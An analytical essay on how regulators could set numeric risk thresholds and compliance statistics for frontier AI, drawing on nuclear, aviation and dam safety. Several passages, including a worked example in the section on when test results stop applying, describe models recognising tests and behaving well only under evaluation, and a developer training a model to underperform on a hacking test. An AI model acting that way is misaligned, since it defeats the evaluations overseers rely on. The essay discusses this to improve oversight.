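The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Providers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. The code's safety and security chapter (2025) comes closer to a rule on uncertainty than the developers' own policies do. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on model capabilities. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, they must also apply a safety margin that allows for problems such as tests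 that fail to bring out a model's full abilities.

The code lets each developer choose the size of this margin. It sets no limit on the probability of harm, and developers may express their risk estimates in numbers or words. A regulator can therefore ask a developer to justify its margin, but can't cite a required minimum.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. HSE also used 50 deaths to define a major industrial accident, but it limited the frequency of such accidents to 1 in 5,000 a year. California's law sets no such limit, and only the word "material" indicates how probable the harm must be.

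The law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess their thresholds, but the thresholds don't have to be numeric. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) overstates this requirement when it says developers must specify measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Vague wording therefore gives developers a legal advantage, because "acceptable levels" is harder to violate than "below 1% a year".

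Other states have concentrated on procedures. The lawyer Tam, in *United States*, lists New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; annual independent compliance audits in Illinois from 2028; and a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. An auditor in Illinois will be able to check whether a company followed its framework, but will have no numeric limit to apply unless the framework contains one.

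Recent proposals would give regulators more power. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled plans in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a law that would let regulators block the training or release of models whose risks they deem unacceptable. A regulator with that power would have to decide which risks are unacceptable and how certain it needs to be before it blocks a model.

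### Models that estimate the risk

A numeric limit is useful only if somebody can estimate the risk. Researchers have begun to publish such estimates. Most divide a harmful scenario into steps, as nuclear analysts do in a PRA, and ask experts for the probabilities that nobody can measure.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends Bayesian networks for this. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts linked by arrows. Each fact has a table that gives its probability under every combination of the facts that influence it. When evidence settles one fact, software updates the probabilities of the others.

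An invented example shows how a network could produce the indicators that Campos and colleagues want. An analyst sees a 30% chance that a new model can plan a major cyberattack and a 20% chance that attackers get around its safeguards. If both are true, the yearly probability of a major attack is 10%, and otherwise it is 0.5%. The total is

0.3 × 0.2 × 10% + 0.94 × 0.5% = 1.1% a year.

Tests then show that the model does have the ability, which raises the risk to

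0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2.4% a year.

To keep the risk below 1%, the developer has to reduce attackers' chance of getting around the safeguards from 20% to about 5%. The test result is the risk indicator, and the 5% is the control indicator.

That 5% depends on the analyst's judgement that a capable model in the wrong hands leads to a major attack in 10% of years. If the right figure is 30%, the safeguards can fail no more than 1.7% of the time. The network's result is a mean if the entries in the tables are the analyst's mean probabilities and the uncertainties about them are independent. If the entries are best estimates of an unspecified kind, the result is too. To get a percentile, the analyst has to put a distribution around each entry and run a simulation.

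*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (SaferAI, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. SaferAI divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Human experts and language models playing the part of experts estimated how a given benchmark score would change each factor. The human experts did so in a Delphi study, in which participants revise their answers after seeing those of others. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates into distributions.

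SaferAI acknowledges that its estimates carry significant uncertainty, but a wider distribution doesn't correct errors that its simulated experts share. These experts are language models trained on much the same text, so a hundred of them may agree closely and still share an error, much like the Dutch risk assessments that all used one program. Close agreement among the simulated experts is therefore weak evidence that the true figure lies within the calculated range.

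For biological misuse, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell back to 0.4% if AI models also had stronger safeguards and DNA orders had to be screened.

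These figures are medians across people, not the median of one assessor's distribution. Suppose five experts answer 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.3%, nearly eight times as high, almost entirely because of the last expert. Under a limit of 1% a year, the system would pass on the median and fail on the mean. Giving outliers less weight, as the Bureau of Reclamation does, is harder to justify here because there are no past failures of this kind to show which experts judge well.

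Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted PRA more directly, applying methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites their work and adds that the use of established risk methods for frontier AI is still limited, and that there is no stable scientific consensus to build on.

### Are numbers premature?

One argument that numeric limits are premature is that most inputs to an AI risk model are opinions, whereas a reactor PRA combines failure rates from thousands of real pumps and valves. Campos and colleagues themselves acknowledge that connecting capabilities to risks quantitatively remains challenging. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the scores for risk analysis may be low because the necessary methods don't exist yet, while companies could adopt better governance practices from other industries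 today.

Unlike a valve, an AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. If a model performs differently under test, more testing can narrow a distribution without making it more accurate.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a mathematical objection. Engineers usually calculate risk by combining the probability of a hazard with its severity. The severity of the end of humanity would appear to be infinite, so even a negligible probability would produce an infinite risk and no model could ever pass. This is a good reason not to multiply the two for such harms, but it doesn't rule out a limit on the probability of a defined scenario. Campos and colleagues also allow this kind of limit, and HSE uses it for major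 accidents.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies do. The risk from a dam or an aircraft likewise depends on how engineers design and maintain it. Regulators set numeric limits in those fields partly to influence such decisions.

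The main argument for numeric thresholds is that a company releasing a model has already accepted some probability of catastrophe without disclosing it. Publishing a figure would let others see whether that probability is rising from one model to the next. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* makes a similar complaint about "meaningful uplift", the term developers use for the help a model gives to someone making a biological weapon. The term identifies the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

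Numbers also make it easier to locate a disagreement. Two people who dispute whether a risk is "acceptable" may differ in their values or in their beliefs about the facts. In the network example, they might find that they disagree only about whether a capable model leads to a major attack in 10% or 30% of years, and then look for evidence on that point. Rough estimates are good enough for this, but a rule that stops a company from training a model when the estimated risk is above 1% a year would need more reliable ones.

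## Which compliance rules could work for frontier AI

A stated confidence level could work for the parts of frontier AI risk that developers can test many times, such as how often people get around a safeguard. The rules from older industries are harder to apply to the total risk of a catastrophe, because each relies on something that frontier AI mostly lacks, such as a record of failures or a design that stays the same for years.

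At the AI Action Summit in 2025, experts from nuclear power, aviation and AI discussed whether such rules could work for frontier AI. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants pointed out that frontier systems are new, keep changing, serve many purposes and have little history of incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

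The reply has some merit, since US regulatory staff suggested a limit on reactor accidents before anyone could calculate their frequency for a whole plant. But nuclear analysts could divide a reactor into pumps, valves and pipes and study the failures of each separately. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can't do this with an AI model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted and nobody designed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers discover a model's capabilities only after training it.

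| Rule | What made it work | Does frontier AI have this? |
|---|---|---|
| Average with an allowance (aviation) | Long service records and independent barriers | No |
| Cautious best estimate (British planning advice) | Analysts usually know which assumption is cautious | Sometimes |
| Prescribed calculation (Dutch chemical sites) | Similar plants that change slowly | Only for test procedures, and briefly |
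| Mean with a separate confidence statement (US dams) | Investigations that can settle the main doubts | For some doubts |
| Upper bound at a stated confidence (IEC 61508) | Many hours of use of an unchanged component | For some tests |
| Mean plus a margin (NASA) | Repeated flights that expose what the model missed | Not yet |
| Knowledge rating (Norwegian platforms) | Familiar designs to compare with new ones | Few |

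### Three experts and one limit

Suppose a regulator limits the probability of an AI-enabled mass-casualty event to 10⁻⁴ a year. It asks three experts to assess a new model and weights their views equally. They agree that a capable group will make a serious attempt about once in ten years, and that the group will have a 10% chance of getting around the model's safeguards. They disagree about the group's chance of then succeeding with the model's help. The optimist says 1 in 10,000, the moderate 1 in 1,000 and the pessimist 1 in 10. Their estimates of the yearly risk are therefore 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³.

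The median is 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the limit. The mean is

(10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³) / 3 = 3.4 × 10⁻⁴,

more than three times the limit. The pessimist contributes 99% of it. If the other two experts cut their estimates to zero, the mean would still be 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. The model would meet the limit on the mean only if the regulator gave the pessimist less than about 9.5% of the weight.

| Rule | Comparison | Verdict |
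|---|---|---|
| Mean with aviation's factor-of-three allowance | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ against 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Fails |
| Best estimate, read as the median | 10⁻⁵ against 10⁻⁴ | Passes |
| Cautious best estimate, using the pessimist's figure | 10⁻³ against 10⁻⁴ | Fails |
| Prescribed calculation | Depends on the prescribed chance of success | Either |
| Mean with a separate confidence statement | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ against 10⁻⁴, with low confidence | Above the limit, but may only lead to a study |
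| 95th percentile | 10⁻³ against 10⁻⁴ | Fails |
| Mean with a safety performance margin of K = 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ against 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Fails |
| Knowledge rating | Weak | The number doesn't settle the matter |

Many real experts give much higher figures than these three. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if current trends continue. That is about 2% a year, or 200 times the limit in the example. The survey covered AI as a whole, not a single model, but if estimates for one model were anywhere near this level, the choice of statistic would hardly matter.

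### An average with an allowance

An airliner's risk builds up over millions of similar flight hours, so an average per hour describes it well. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be an average per conversation. If a model has a billion conversations a day, a limit of 10⁻⁴ a year comes to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ per conversation, far too low for anyone to test. The developer could also halve the average by attracting enough harmless users to double the number of conversations, without making the public any safer. A regulator can avoid this problem by limiting the total risk per year, as in the example.

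The FAA's allowance is harder to apply to AI. The FAA accepts results up to three times its limit, partly because decades of service suggest that its limits, data and tolerances work together. AI has no similar record, so nobody can say whether a factor of three is generous or strict. A factor of ten would raise the threshold to 10⁻³, and the example model, at 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, would pass.

Aviation also relies on independent barriers and doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic. Touzet and colleagues compared five sectors, including nuclear power and finance, and found that all of them combine probabilistic estimates with firm requirements like the one on single failures.

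Suppose an AI model wrongly answers 1% of dangerous requests, and a separate filter misses 1% of dangerous answers. If the two fail independently, 1 dangerous request in 10,000 gets through. If a tenth of the requests that get past the model also get past the filter, 1 in 1,000 gets through. Developers could measure how often their safeguards fail together, but this wouldn't give them a firm guarantee. Touzet and colleagues doubt that anyone can provide strong guarantees for today's opaque models, and call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

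### Cautious assumptions

HSE can tolerate overestimating risk in its planning advice because a refusal has relatively minor consequences. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends similar caution for AI. It suggests setting some capability thresholds halfway to the level of a human expert, and ignoring safeguards when setting some limits because users can often get around them. Ignoring safeguards in the example multiplies every estimate by ten, which puts the median exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁴.

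Ignoring safeguards when estimating risk suits open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model if the estimate is wrong. The argument is weaker for a hosted model, which stays on the developer's computers and can be withdrawn. Ignoring a hosted model's safeguards also gives the developer no credit for improving them.

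A more general objection is that analysts may not know which assumptions are cautious. Anterola, Ball and colleagues modelled the extra harm that AI could cause through cybercrime in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). They consider their model conservative about the number of attacks but not in every respect, because it already assumes that AI raises some attackers' chance of success. A regulator might still accept cautious assumptions without knowing how cautious they are when it can't reverse a decision, such as allowing the release of open weights, because overestimating the risk is then the safer mistake.

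### A prescribed calculation

The Dutch government could prescribe a calculation for chemical sites because pressurised tanks are much alike. To do the same in the three-expert example, a regulator would have to prescribe the attackers' chance of success. The model would pass if the regulator chose 1 in 1,000, fail at 1 in 10, and be exactly at the limit at 1 in 100, a figure that none of the experts gave. This would treat every developer the same, but the regulator would be imposing a number on which the experts disagree.

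The cyber model shows how much such a choice can matter. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They compare the extra harm from one capable model with a benchmark of $1 billion a year. To keep the extra harm below that benchmark, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be if the model were open to the public.

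The extra harm is proportional to the starting figure, so the target would be 7.5% at the bottom of the interval and 0.75% at the top. A programme that limited the model to trusted customers and cut access to 5% would pass if cybercrime costs $100 billion and fail if it costs $500 billion. Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative and acknowledge that whether trusted access passes depends on them. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to derive any number.

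Prescribed inputs would also go out of date quickly. Cybench, the hacking test in the fictional example by Campos and colleagues, can no longer separate the best models, which score about 93%. No model released before 2026 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, but two released in April 2026 did.

Attackers have changed just as fast. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes a criminal with limited skills who used AI to steal data from 17 organisations and extort them within a month in early 2025. By that November, investigators had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI did 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign without human help. A calculation that a regulator fixed in January would not have accounted for this development.

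A regulator could instead prescribe only the tests, including the software around the AI model, the computing budget and the number of runs, and let companies choose the rest of the risk model. Tests are easier to revise than a whole calculation, and auditors could still compare companies. Anterola and colleagues recommend a shared measurement procedure of this kind, with common minimum thresholds that any company could make stricter for itself.

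### Confidence statements and knowledge ratings

The Bureau of Reclamation can drill a borehole to find out whether a dam has a filter layer. AI developers can similarly resolve some uncertainties by testing safeguards or running trials to measure how much a model helps novices. But no affordable study can establish how many groups will attempt a mass-casualty attack in the next ten years.

A safety case usually supports a yes-or-no claim, such as that releasing a system doesn't pose unacceptable cyber risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes expressing confidence as the probability that such a claim is true, and uses a framework called Assurance 2.0 to estimate it. The method can show developers which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work.

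In the three-expert example, the probability that the risk is below the limit is two-thirds. If the pessimist's estimate were ten times higher, that probability would stay the same, but the mean would be ten times higher. A decision-maker therefore needs to know the mean as well as the confidence.

A separate confidence statement can delay action, as it can for dams. A developer could keep selling a model while studying the risk, then replace the model before finishing the study. Regulators could prevent this by making restriction the default. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests banning AI from certain uses where the risk estimates are very uncertain, even if the estimated risk is not yet critical.

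A Norwegian knowledge rating would be easy to apply to the example. Estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000 fail Ersdal's test of whether separate teams would agree, so the knowledge would be rated weak. But almost every frontier model would get the same grade, so the rating wouldn't help a regulator choose between them. Grading each part of the estimate separately would be more useful. Knowledge of how well the safeguards work could be strong even if knowledge of the attackers was weak.

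### A margin for omitted scenarios

NASA's analysts could estimate how much their risk models had missed because the Shuttle, other rockets and nuclear reactors stayed in use long enough to have accidents. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and a developer may replace an AI model before learning much from its use. K, the ratio of total risk to modelled risk, would therefore be a guess. But a regulator that leaves out the margin is also guessing, because it assumes that K is 1, meaning that the risk model has missed nothing.

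Developers could get some evidence about K from smaller failures. Suppose a developer predicts that outsiders will find 20 serious ways around its safeguards in the six months after release, and they find 100. The ratio of 5 would be a starting point for K, although the ratio for catastrophes could be very different.

A rule with a margin must still specify which statistic to compare with the limit. With K = 5, the limit on the modelled risk falls to 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and the model in the example still passes on the median but fails on the mean.

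### Upper bounds from repeated tests

IEC 61508 can require a confidence level because manufacturers can observe many similar components for a long time. AI developers can also repeat some tests often enough to use the same statistics. Suppose the developer in the example hires testers to attack its safeguards in 300 separate campaigns, each as long and as well funded as a real attack. If none succeeds, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the chance that a campaign gets around the safeguards.

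Using 1% instead of 10% divides every expert's estimate by ten. The mean falls to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, and the model passes. The experts still disagree just as much about what attackers could do once past the safeguards.

The same method works for dangerous capabilities, but the choice of bound determines whether uncertainty counts for or against the developer. Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once the lower confidence bound on a model's success rate on the 32-step attack is above zero. One success always puts that bound above zero, however many runs there are, so a single success in ten runs would trigger the safeguards, even though the rule is meant to stop one lucky run from doing so.

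A result with no successes is also weak evidence of safety when there are few runs. After ten runs without a success, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 26%. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing all ten runs. If the regulator wanted 95% confidence that the rate was below 5%, the developer would need 59 runs without a success.

Ten runs are also too few to compare models reliably. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two runs out of ten, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 56%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six, which gives an interval of 26% to 88%, though an earlier report had put the number at three. Results also depend on how much computing power the tester allows. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% from a tenfold increase, with no sign of levelling off, so an attacker with more computing power might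 succeed where the testers failed.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certification rule for AI systems in general. A regulator would publicly set an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies, and would certify a system only if a statistical upper bound on its failure rate was below that figure. Their example is a car's emergency braking system, with 99% confidence and aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

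That example isn't practical with Hoeffding's inequality, the formula used to calculate the sample size. Even if every test gave a perfect result, bringing the bound down to 10⁻⁹ would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, this would take more than 70,000 years. A bound of 1% would take about 23,000 images, or 459 with the zero-failure formula from functional safety. The method also covers only accidental failures, such as those caused by glare or a scratched lens, and not deliberate attacks, which are the main concern in the three-expert example.

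### When test results stop applying

An upper bound is valid only if the tests resemble real use, and attackers have every reason to find methods that the testers didn't try. Suppose there is a 10% chance in any year that someone publishes a way around the safeguards that always works. The average chance of getting past them is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%,

slightly more than the experts assumed before any testing. The mean risk rises to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, and the model fails again. Thousands more tests of known methods wouldn't change this.

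The tests also have to measure the chance that a whole campaign succeeds. If the 1% applied to each prompt instead, an attacker who tried 100 independent prompts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests 5–20% of the time after minor changes in formatting.

A model that recognises tests can invalidate the confidence bound. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real cases, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in them. It then misbehaves in only 0.25% of tests and has a 47% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. If it passes them all, the developer would report 95% confidence that the rate of misbehaviour in real use is below 1%, when it is 5%.

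Updates create a similar problem because test results apply only to the version tested. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update. Lee and colleagues point out that a company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. Even if every version is tested, frequent updates make it more likely that an unsafe one will pass. If a developer releases 12 versions a year and each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding, there is a 45% chance that at least one version will pass 300 tests without a failure and appear to have a failure rate below 1%.

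### Proposals that name a statistic

Neither the EU's code of practice nor California's law names a compliance statistic for catastrophic AI risk, but several researchers have proposed one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* says developers can check whether the mean uplift a model gives would-be attackers is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the mean's confidence interval is. If the interval includes the threshold, the paper recommends testing more people.

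Suppose the threshold is an increase of 20 percentage points in the share of novices who complete a laboratory task. A trial finds an increase of 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to 26. The model passes if the rule compares the mean with the threshold, but fails if it compares the upper end of the interval. With four times as many participants and the same average increase, the interval would narrow to between 2 and 18 points, and the model would pass under either rule.

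Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a rule that applies for as long as an AI system is in use. They define risk as expected harm and set separate risk budgets for the system's data, hardware and models. The operator must be able to show that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every part will stay within its budget over a set period. This clearly separates the two kinds of uncertainty, using a mean for chance and a percentile for lack of knowledge. In the three-expert example, the probability of staying within the limit is two-thirds, so the model would fail for any δ below one-third.

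Banerjee and Raju's software would continually update the probability that a system's risk exceeds its budget, based on the system's behavior, and would restrict the system when its risk was too high. They acknowledge that nobody can observe the risk directly and that their guarantees hold only if the software's probabilities are well calibrated. To check the calibration, an operator would need to know how often the true risk had exceeded its budget. That may be feasible for frequent, minor harms, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

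*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that researchers should put bounds on the worst cases instead of relying on averages, because average performance reveals little when a few outcomes are extremely harmful. The paper cites nuclear regulators as a precedent, saying they use explicit uncertainty analysis instead of point estimates. This is only partly right, since the NRC asks for that analysis but still compares a mean with its guidelines.

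The objection is also much stronger for average test scores than for averages of experts' risk estimates. An average over thousands of tests can hide a rare disaster, but a mean of several experts' estimates depends mostly on the highest one.

| Proposal | What it measures | Compliance statistic |
|---|---|---|
| *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* | Uplift | Mean, or upper end of a confidence interval |
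| Anterola and colleagues | Harm from misuse | Mean |
| Anterola and colleagues | Success in a simulated cyberattack | Lower confidence bound |
| Levy and Perl | Failure rate in defined conditions | Upper confidence bound |
| Banerjee and Raju | Expected harm from each part of a system | Probability of staying within budget |

### What each rule rewards

A percentile rule gives developers a reason to fund research that narrows the range of an estimate, but also a reason to find experts who state narrow ranges. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. Suppose the moderate in the example gives a best guess of 10⁻⁵ and a range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. If the moderate is 90% confident in that range, the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution fitted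 to these answers is 10⁻⁴, which just meets the limit. If the moderate is 50% confident, the 95th percentile is 2.7 × 10⁻³, 27 times the limit.

A regulator could judge which level of confidence is justified by first testing the experts on similar questions with known answers and seeing how often their ranges contain the true value.

Under a mean rule, the choice of experts matters more. If the developer could add eight experts who all said 10⁻⁵, the mean would fall to 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ and the model would pass. Conversely, a single critic on a panel of three could make the model fail with an estimate above 3 × 10⁻⁴, even if the other two experts said zero. The regulator could reduce both problems by choosing the panel and its weights before anyone gives an estimate. The median is harder to manipulate, but a pessimist who happened to be right would have little effect on it.

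A prescribed calculation gives developers an incentive to design their models to suit it. If the calculation uses a hacking test, a developer could train its model to do badly on that test while leaving similar abilities intact. Participants in the OECD meeting left open how to make thresholds harder to game. Keeping some of the tests secret and changing them often is a partial answer.

Testing rules also affect how hard developers look for danger. A developer that wants to avoid Anterola and colleagues' trigger benefits from running fewer tests, so Anterola and colleagues want the number of runs fixed in advance. Under an upper-bound rule, a developer benefits from running more tests, but it may choose easy ones. It may also repeat a failed set of tests and report only the successful one. Even if the true failure rate is exactly at the limit, a developer that repeats the set 14 times has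 about an even chance of passing at least once at 95% confidence.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns against setting thresholds so low that anything a test can detect would cross them, because this would punish developers for testing carefully. A trigger that requires only one successful cyberattack is nearly that low. Anterola and colleagues defend zero on the grounds that it is harder to dispute than a boundary such as 5%.

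### Possible combinations

Regulators could combine these rules in several ways. The results below are for the three-expert example after the 300 successful tests of its safeguards, assuming that those tests represent real attacks:

| Option | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for the parts that developers can test, mean for the total | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵; passes | A new method of attack could invalidate the tests |
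| The same, with a margin of K = 5 | Limit falls to 2 × 10⁻⁵; fails | Little evidence for the size of K |
| 95th percentile of the total | 10⁻⁴; just passes | Depends on how the experts state their uncertainty |
| Mean for the total, with access limited where knowledge is weak | Passes, but the developer may only host the model and not release its weights | Grading the knowledge takes judgement |
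| Prescribed tests, with the developer's own risk model and an outside audit | Depends on the audited model | Auditors need expertise and access |

The last option resembles the arrangement that Touzet and colleagues outline, in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance. A regulator could add a firm requirement to any of these options, for example that no single safeguard failure may give an attacker access to a dangerous capability.

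A regulator that combines rules also has to avoid counting the same caution twice. In the second option, the 1% chance of getting around the safeguards is already a 95% upper bound. With a flat prior, the mean chance after 300 tests without a failure is about 0.33%. Using that figure lowers the mean total risk to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the model passes even with the margin. The rule would therefore have to specify whether to use means or upper bounds for the tested parts of the calculation.
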